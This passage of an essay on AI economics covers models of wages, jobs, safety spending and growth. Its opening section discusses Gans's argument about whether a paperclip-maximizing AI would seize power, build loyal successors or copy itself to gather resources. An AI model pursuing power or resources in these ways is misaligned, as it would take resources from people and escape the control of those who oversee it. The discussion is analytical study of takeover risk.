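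A paperclip AI that wanted more power would therefore have to switch on an AI that pursued power for its own sake and would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI. The new AI would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power instead of making paperclips, so the paperclip AI does better if it never switches the new one on. It can still use research AIs, for instance to find a way to make paperclips from wood, because they have no power to seize anything. The research AIs would not switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason the paperclip AI would not. In this world AIs obtain resources only through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that a paperclip AI cannot make people worse off.

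### Objections to the argument

An AI might change itself instead of building another AI. Gans concedes that if it could do this while staying committed to its original goal, his result would fail and the paperclip apocalypse would again be possible. He says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible, and that researchers should focus on this question.

An AI might also build a successor that shares its goal. One early reader pointed out that the AI already has code describing what it wants, which should be easier to copy than human morality is to write down. Another replied that the goal may not be in a separate piece of code that the AI can reuse. That fairly describes today's neural networks, but an AI could avoid the problem by copying all of itself. One copy could then study how to gain power while the others made paperclips. Their interests would not have to conflict, because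 they would all have the same final goal.

Gans also considers a case in which the paperclip AI orders its successor to gather resources for it. He argues that the successor could never be sure it had enough power and could not reverse being switched off, so it would keep accumulating power with resources its maker wanted for paperclips. This worry is reasonable for a successor whose job is to gain power, but it applies less well to one that itself wants paperclips and would stop gathering power when more of it no longer helped to make them.

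An AI that values every extra paperclip equally would accept a large risk of losing control to a successor if the possible gain were large enough. Suppose it can make a million paperclips if it stays weak and a trillion if it builds a successor that remains loyal. It should build the successor as long as the chance of loyalty is better than one in a million. Gans, however, wrote on Digitopoly that the paperclip AI must be "100 percent certain" of keeping control, or it will fear that the wrong kind of self-improvement will destroy it. His proof excludes the gamble because it assumes that a successor has no chance of staying loyal.

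Finally, people can deliberately build an AI to seek power. Gans's proof is about AIs with other goals, and he has acknowledged that humans who create AIs to acquire power may be the greater threat. His paper is best read, much as he describes it, as a list of conditions under which one kind of accident would not happen. He remains optimistic about avoiding that kind of accident, and in September 2025 he titled a newsletter post "I think we will be OK", with the subtitle "from AI deciding to kill us that is".

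### Can good intentions keep AGI safe?

In his second model, from the 2023 working paper *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans studies the choices of the organizations that build AI rather than those of the AI itself. He assumes that AGI is dangerous, that safe versions are possible, and that some funders would pay for a safe version even if it earned less. He concludes that an organization founded by these funders could not minimize the harm from unrestricted AGI sold by ordinary companies.

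In 2023, Gans found that the organization had neither the incentive nor the ability to draw users away from unrestricted products after the companies released them, and that it could not prevent the problem by acting before the release. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, the version published in Management Science, Gans (2025) concludes instead that the organization could limit the use of unrestricted products, but only at a "prohibitive financial cost". It therefore does not try to act before the companies do.

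The change matters for policy because, if the obstacle is cost, a government might pay it or make unrestricted products more expensive to sell. Gans's result concerns what private funders can do through competition, so it does not show that regulation would fail too.

### How much is safety worth?

In his chapter for the Stanford workshop, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) takes the risk of extinction as given and calculates how much it is worth paying to reduce it, rather than asking whether an AI would seize power.

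US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person, about $85,000. How much a country should spend depends on how well the spending works. In his baseline, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade and that no amount of money could remove more than half of this risk. He also assumes that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

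| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The average best share was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mainly those where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Nobody has good data on how much safety a given amount of money buys, so Jones had to choose the range himself. His results make a good case that spending a lot could be worthwhile, but they cannot show that any particular safety program is worth funding.

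The size of the risk matters just as much. With a risk of 0.1% and the other baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is nothing. Someone convinced by Gans's paperclip argument might lower their estimate that far for an AI that acts on its own, but the argument is no reason to worry less about people misusing AI, for example to design a deadly virus. Jones counts both dangers. In a survey he cites, AI researchers' median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, which is well above his baseline.

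### Genius on demand

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's chapter for the workshop, *Genius on Demand* (2025), is about work and assumes that AI is under control. They place questions on a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. The distance *d* from the middle measures how far a question is from existing knowledge.

Routine workers, such as junior doctors who apply standard diagnoses, estimate an answer from the known one. Their average squared error grows in proportion to *d*. An exact answer is worth 1, and an estimate is worth 1 minus its squared error divided by *q*, which measures how much error is tolerable in a decision. A routine worker's answer is therefore worth 1 − *d*/*q* on average. When *d* exceeds *q*, giving no answer is better, because it is worth 0.

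A genius works out the exact answer from scratch, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. A human genius is worth 1 − *ηd*² and an AI genius 1 − *η*_AI*d*², where *η* and *η*_AI measure how costly it is for each to create new knowledge. Agrawal and his co-authors assume that *η*_AI is at least as large as *η*, so the AI is never better than the best humans. The table shows what each kind of worker is worth when *q* = 0.25, *η* = 1 and *η*_AI = 2.

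| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Before AI arrives, human geniuses are scarce, so a manager assigns them to the questions where they add the most. On a question at a distance of 0.1, a genius adds 0.39 to what a routine worker would achieve. The gain is 0.94 at 0.25, where routine workers become useless, and falls to 0.75 at 0.5. Human geniuses therefore work on questions near the limit of what routine workers can do, and many of the farthest questions go unanswered.

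In the short run, the firm gains an unlimited supply of AI geniuses but doesn't change routine workers' tasks. A human genius's advantage over the AI is (*η*_AI − *η*)*d*², which grows from 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.25 at a distance of 0.5. The manager therefore moves human geniuses to the farthest questions. The AI answers the nearer questions they leave, along with others that nobody had answered.

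In the long run, the manager can also reassign routine work. The AI is at least as good as a routine worker when *η*_AI*d*² ≤ *d*/*q*, or equivalently *d* ≤ 1/(*η*_AI*q*). This holds for every question that routine workers can answer if *η*_AI ≤ 1/*q*². In the example, 1/*q*² is 16 and *η*_AI is 2, so routine workers lose all their work.

Agrawal and colleagues say that AI may completely displace routine workers if its efficiency approaches that of human geniuses. Their formula shows that this could happen even if AI were much less efficient. In the example, AI could be sixteen times as costly as a human genius at creating knowledge and still replace every routine worker. If it were twenty times as costly, routine workers could keep only the hardest questions they can answer, those between 0.2 and 0.25.

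### What the model leaves out

Routine workers lose so easily partly because the AI costs nothing to run. The model leaves out wages and the price of computing power, which Pascual Restrepo discusses in another chapter. If an answer from the AI cost 0.2 more than one from a routine worker, routine workers in the example would keep all questions within about 0.05 of the known answer, where their estimates are nearly right anyway. The model also treats new knowledge as temporary, so a genius's discovery never gives routine workers another known answer to start from.

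Agrawal and his co-authors recognize that they have modeled AI as a replacement for workers, and that it may prove most valuable as a tool for people to use. Goldfarb gave one reason in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast. If the tasks in a job depend on one another and AI takes over some of them, the worker can concentrate on the rest and get better at them, which makes those tasks harder to automate.

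Wladawsky-Berger describes a policy essay in which Agrawal and Gans expect much of the new capacity to sit idle at first, because firms will lack the means to test what the AI proposes. They want governments to reward experiments and help firms share the results. The essay extends their older argument that large gains come only after organizations change, though they now expect AI to compete first with top experts and only later with routine workers.

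In his comment on the chapter, Luis Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, objects that a cheaper machine does not by itself make people redundant. What matters is what remains scarce once AI is everywhere. He builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs and describes three cases:

- **Computing power is scarce.** There are more valuable problems than computers can handle. Everyone has work, because a person who solves a problem saves expensive computer time.
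- **Computing power is abundant and AI needs no human help.** People who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and most income goes to whoever owns the remaining problems worth solving.
- **Computing power is abundant but every task still needs a person.** All income goes to workers, and their wages become more equal. Radiology resembles this case. AI systems beat radiologists on some tests by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their pay are at record highs, because hospitals still need someone to handle unusual cases and take responsibility.

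Garicano adds that entrepreneurs can create new problems for AI by turning a vague need into a clear task with the right data and a way to check the result. Suppose an average task produces 0.8 when the AI does it and costs 0.3 to prepare. Entrepreneurs will keep preparing tasks until computing power is scarce again and its price reaches 0.5, the difference between the two. If preparation costs 0.9, they stop, and people with less knowledge than the AI lose their work. Mass redundancy therefore requires independent AI, more computing power than there are problems, and a high cost of creating new ones. This is a useful correction to "Genius on Demand", where only the AI's ability matters. But Garicano's result guarantees only that wages stay above zero, so they could still be very low.

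### Do people keep the hardest questions?

According to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they reported in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Earlier that month, an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (November 2026).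 Lean has certified that proof too, and human experts have gone through it and understood it, Scott Aaronson wrote in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026).

The 2025 chapter predates these proofs, so applying its model to them is an inference. If the Riemann hypothesis counts as a question far from existing knowledge, its proof is evidence that *η*_AI can be smaller than *η*, at least in mathematics. The chapter's advice about human geniuses would then no longer hold. With *η*_AI = 0.5, for example, at a distance of 0.5 an AI genius is worth 0.875 and a human genius is worth 0.75. The human's disadvantage is greatest on the farthest questions, and a manager with unlimited AI would have no reason to use human geniuses.

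The evidence is not decisive, because a hard question may still be close to what is already known. A proof can combine many steps that each stay close to known methods, and the model includes no way to measure a question's distance in advance. Computers can also check proofs, which gives an AI much clearer feedback than it gets in fields such as medicine or business strategy. And Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, although he said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis". Even so, the assumption that people keep their advantage on the hardest questions now needs to be justified, and in mathematics it looks wrong.

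In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also make a different case for human experts. They describe AI as a tool that helps scientists search through possible combinations, not as full automation, and consider human judgment "indispensable" for tasks such as weighing trade-offs and inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. The Riemann proof does not refute this, since a human had stated the hypothesis and generations of mathematicians had decided it mattered. But it does suggest that the human share of a discovery can shrink to choosing the question and giving some early guidance.

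Goldfarb expects the human share to shrink in other work too. He told Justified Posteriors that he had not foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgment as well. But some kinds of judgment leave too little data, and people's tastes change. He thinks AI is a long way from the point where people contribute only by telling machines what people want, but that even the most capable machines would still need them to do that. This conclusion assumes that the machines' goals are to help humans, which the makers of Bostrom's paperclip AI failed to ensure.

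## What do Korinek and Brynjolfsson expect for wages, jobs and growth?

Korinek thinks that if AI learns to do everything people do, growth could become several times faster and wages could collapse. Brynjolfsson focuses more on whether companies use AI to replace workers or to help them. Korinek mostly models a future economy, while Brynjolfsson has mostly measured how AI has affected firms and workers so far.

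### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. Machines can do every task that needs less than a threshold amount of computing power, and this threshold rises as computing improves. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of any one holds back total output.

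Automation pushes wages in both directions. Higher output makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable, but workers also crowd into fewer of them. The balance depends on how much capital (machines, buildings and computers) the economy has. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks and there are *K* units of capital for each worker, a worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as *K* is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Otherwise, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy all workers, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

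The table applies the model with *K* = 10 and an elasticity of substitution (how easily one task can replace another) of 0.5. Output per worker is then *Y* = 1/[Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²], and the wage is [(1 − Φ)*Y*]².

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
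| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation can therefore help workers for a long time and then turn against them quickly.

People also save and build more machines, which makes labor scarce again. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, capital can eventually grow by 18% a year. If people always keep some tasks, but their share shrinks by 1% a year, wages rise by 2% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, capital grows too slowly and wages collapse, even though people still have some tasks. And if there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines will one day do them all, and wages will collapse however much people save.

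Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. They took the 20-year and 5-year periods from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
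| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but never all | Growth continues | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the paper's starting values, wages in a collapse fall to a little over a third of their original level and stay there while output multiplies. The 18% growth rate follows from assumptions about how productive capital is, and is not an estimate of what AI can do.

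The model also treats the list of basic tasks as fixed. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI, for example, still consists of defining a goal, typing and checking the result. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by contrast, new tasks for people can restore labor's share of income. Korinek and Suh consider other ways to protect wages. Society could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or slow automation, though slowing it would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. A shortage of a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, would hurt workers by holding back the growth of capital.

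### Pay and the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, his chapter for the Stanford workshop, Restrepo (2025) also assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune quotes him as writing that much of today's work "may never be automated".

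Wages would approach the value of the computing power that could do the same work, so even people who kept their jobs could see their pay fall. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant would earn $30,000 a year elsewhere, a company has no reason to pay the accountant more than that. Labor's share of income would also approach zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of workers does not. If people and computers each produce 1 unit, labor's share is half. If computers' output then grows to 99 units, labor's share falls to 1%, even if wages stay the same.

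Labor's share of income can therefore shrink toward zero while pay holds steady or even rises. In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would sharply raise growth and lower labor's share, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

### Taxing consumption, then AI

Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue as AI displaces workers. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) suggest that governments could at first rely mainly on taxing consumption, so that people who live off their capital pay tax when they spend. They add that governments would need to distinguish services that people consume from investments that make the economy more productive, because a tax on all computing power would fall on both a chatbot that entertains someone and a laboratory that uses AI to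 develop drugs.

In the later stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources, so a tax on human consumption misses much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem. Taxing them more now leaves them less to grow with, just as cutting more timber now leaves less forest to grow. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer income today to income later. The proposal assumes that governments can still tax systems more capable than themselves, which is a version of the control problem.

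### Korinek's views in 2026

Korinek now leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, so his employer has a commercial interest in his subject. He told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that fully automating AI research might bring an explosion of growth "within as little as three years". A working paper he co-wrote, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), gives a longer period in its abstract. It simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research in other fields, and growth explodes within six years. Advances in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Both periods are conditional on AI taking over AI research, so they are not forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

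*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths for the United States to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. It is less dramatic about research than Korinek's other 2026 model and covers jobs in more detail. It defines "cognitive" workers as those in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
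|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

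Electricians and construction workers do well in the extreme scenario largely because the model leaves out advances in robotics. If robots could do physical work too, the outcome would look more like the wage collapse in Korinek's 2024 paper.

Workers as a whole earn about as much in the extreme scenario as they would without AI, because their share of income falls from about 60% to 45% but the economy is 32% larger. Cognitive workers, however, lose 31% of their combined pay. Making up this loss would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, and Korinek and his co-authors say no society has ever compensated people for technological change on that scale.

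Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks they are too pessimistic. Over ten years, many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead. Governments could also shift taxes from labor to consumption. If workers receive 45% of income and do 45% of the spending, each dollar of tax shifted this way saves them 55 cents. He adds that US unemployment benefits quickly rose to about 2.5% of GDP in 2020. But his examples fall well short of 9%. A tax shift worth 5% of GDP would give workers 2.75% of GDP, spread across all of them, not just those who had lost pay.

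Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI improves and how fast it spreads.

### Replacing workers or helping them

Brynjolfsson set out his main worry in a 2022 essay, "The Turing Trap". Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person, and Brynjolfsson thinks AI developers have pursued imitation too far. A machine that imitates workers can replace them. They then lose the power to bargain for a share of what it produces, and depend on its owner. The trap is that people without economic power may also lack the political power to change the arrangement. When a machine helps workers do something new, its owner still needs them, so they can insist on a share. Brynjolfsson argues that engineers, executives and governments all have too much incentive to automate, partly because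 the US taxes labor more heavily than capital.

He also thinks imitation limits growth. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had free pottery and tunics, but no vaccines.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied in a 2023 paper, "The Turing Transformation", that automating one person's task can widen what other people can do. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorizing the city's streets. When navigation software automated that skill, the experienced drivers lost an advantage, and many people who could drive but didn't know the streets gained work. The three therefore want researchers and governments to judge an AI by its effect on workers as a whole, rather than by whether its makers set out to imitate people.

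The reply works when many people could do a job if they didn't need one scarce skill. It is less reassuring if AI can also do the rest of the job. For example, self-driving cars don't help people who can drive but can't navigate get work as drivers.

### Evidence from call centers and payrolls

"Generative AI at Work", Brynjolfsson's best-known study of a natural experiment, supports the Toronto organizers' point. In the paper, published in final form in 2025, he, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained most, and agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents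 without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

The assistant had learned from conversations with customers and passed on the habits of the best agents. It narrowed the gap between workers by copying a skill, as the Toronto organizers describe. But the study covers one company and measures output per hour, so it can't show how many agents a company will hire once each can do more.

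Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, measured employment directly with records from the payroll company ADP. They found no widespread loss of jobs, but young people in occupations exposed to AI had fallen behind. They updated the results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. About half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared.

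Companies are mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI to assist workers, as "The Turing Trap" implies. Older workers do better in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice, which is harder for an AI to learn from text.

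Critics have suggested that the decline was caused by rising interest rates, which hit technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied that interest rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

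Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other problems that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before most people used generative AI. The gaps are also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring depend more than before on the statistical method. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported in 2025 that chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or hours in the occupations they studied. The American data are a good reason to worry about young workers, but they do not show how much of the gap AI caused.

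### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson expects AI's benefits to appear late in economic statistics, possibly after an apparent drop in productivity. He, Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts AI has to train people, organize its data and redesign its work. Statisticians count the hours this takes but not most of what the company gets for them, so they underestimate its productivity at first. Later, they overestimate it because the company is benefiting from new systems that they didn't count as an investment.

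*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) found such a curve in US Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first as factories built up unfinished stock, bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that survived the dip later grew faster on average, but this average leaves out the firms that didn't survive, so it makes adopting AI look safer than it was.

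Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that US productivity figures had begun to reflect AI. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reached a similar view after a large upward revision to the data, and reports that Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, now agrees. A critical post by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing puts productivity growth at 2.7% and employment growth at only 181,000 jobs, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Output per worker rises whenever the economy grows and companies hire little, whatever their reason for not hiring. Korinek reads the same statistics differently, and told Cole in September 2026 that in the broad economic data "you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

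### Could AI plan an economy?

In their chapter for the Stanford workshop, Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI might make central decisions more efficient than decentralized ones. The economist Friedrich Hayek had defended markets by arguing that central planners would always do badly, because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what the neighborhood will buy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could extract much of this local knowledge and process it in one place. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, they also warn that this would concentrate power.

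The argument applies to large companies as well as governments. A retail chain that can see every store's sales and simulate its customers has less need to leave decisions to store managers. But the payroll study suggests a limit, because knowledge gained through practice appears to be harder to extract. People may also stop producing information if someone else takes it and profits from it. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet model this danger in the same volume.

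### How much can AI speed up growth?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, which is that research consists of many tasks and the ones AI can't do limit overall progress. For example, a new drug still has to go through trials, however quickly an AI designs it. Progress depends on the share of tasks AI can do (*γ*), how much more cost-effective it is than people at those tasks (*C*), and how strong the bottlenecks are. With fairly strong bottlenecks (*θ* = −1 in his model), AI multiplies the rate of progress from a given research budget by 1/[*γ*/√*C* + (1 − *γ*)]².

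If AI does half the research tasks and is 100 times as cost-effective as people, research goes 3.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely capable AI could make it at most 4 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the same hundredfold advantage makes research 28 times as fast, and the limit is 100 times. Making AI useful for more kinds of research can speed up progress more than making it much better at a few.

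Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a million AI researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine their results, which standard growth models assume they can do without limit. Its author still thinks an explosion is likely. Korinek's own scenarios to 2030 fit Jones's view for now. Because research still needs physical work, faster innovation adds well under 1% to labor productivity even in the extreme case.

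Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives 0.66%. He then lowered the figure to 0.53% because he expected later uses of AI to involve harder tasks.

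By late 2026, Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom of the range. In scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, total factor productivity (TFP) is 0.7% higher by 2030 if AI progress is modest, 3.1% higher if it is substantial and 13.4% higher if it is extreme. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings partly on an early version of the call-center study, when AI mostly suggested text to a worker. Users now hand over whole tasks in about half of conversations on Claude's website and in about three quarters of its use through other software. If AI affected 12% of tasks, as in the substantial scenario, Acemoglu's cost savings would raise TFP by 1.7%.

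Evidence from companies also points above his estimate, though not to an explosion. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) found that US public companies investing more in AI had faster productivity growth in recent years. A company one standard deviation above the average in AI investment gained about one percentage point a year from 2018 to 2024, according to Smith School of Business' *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*. The gains built up over several years, consistent with the J-curve. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 executives, also found gains, the largest in finance and high-skill services. But companies that invest heavily in AI may be better run to begin with, and some of their gains may come at the expense of competitors, so national productivity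 could rise by much less.
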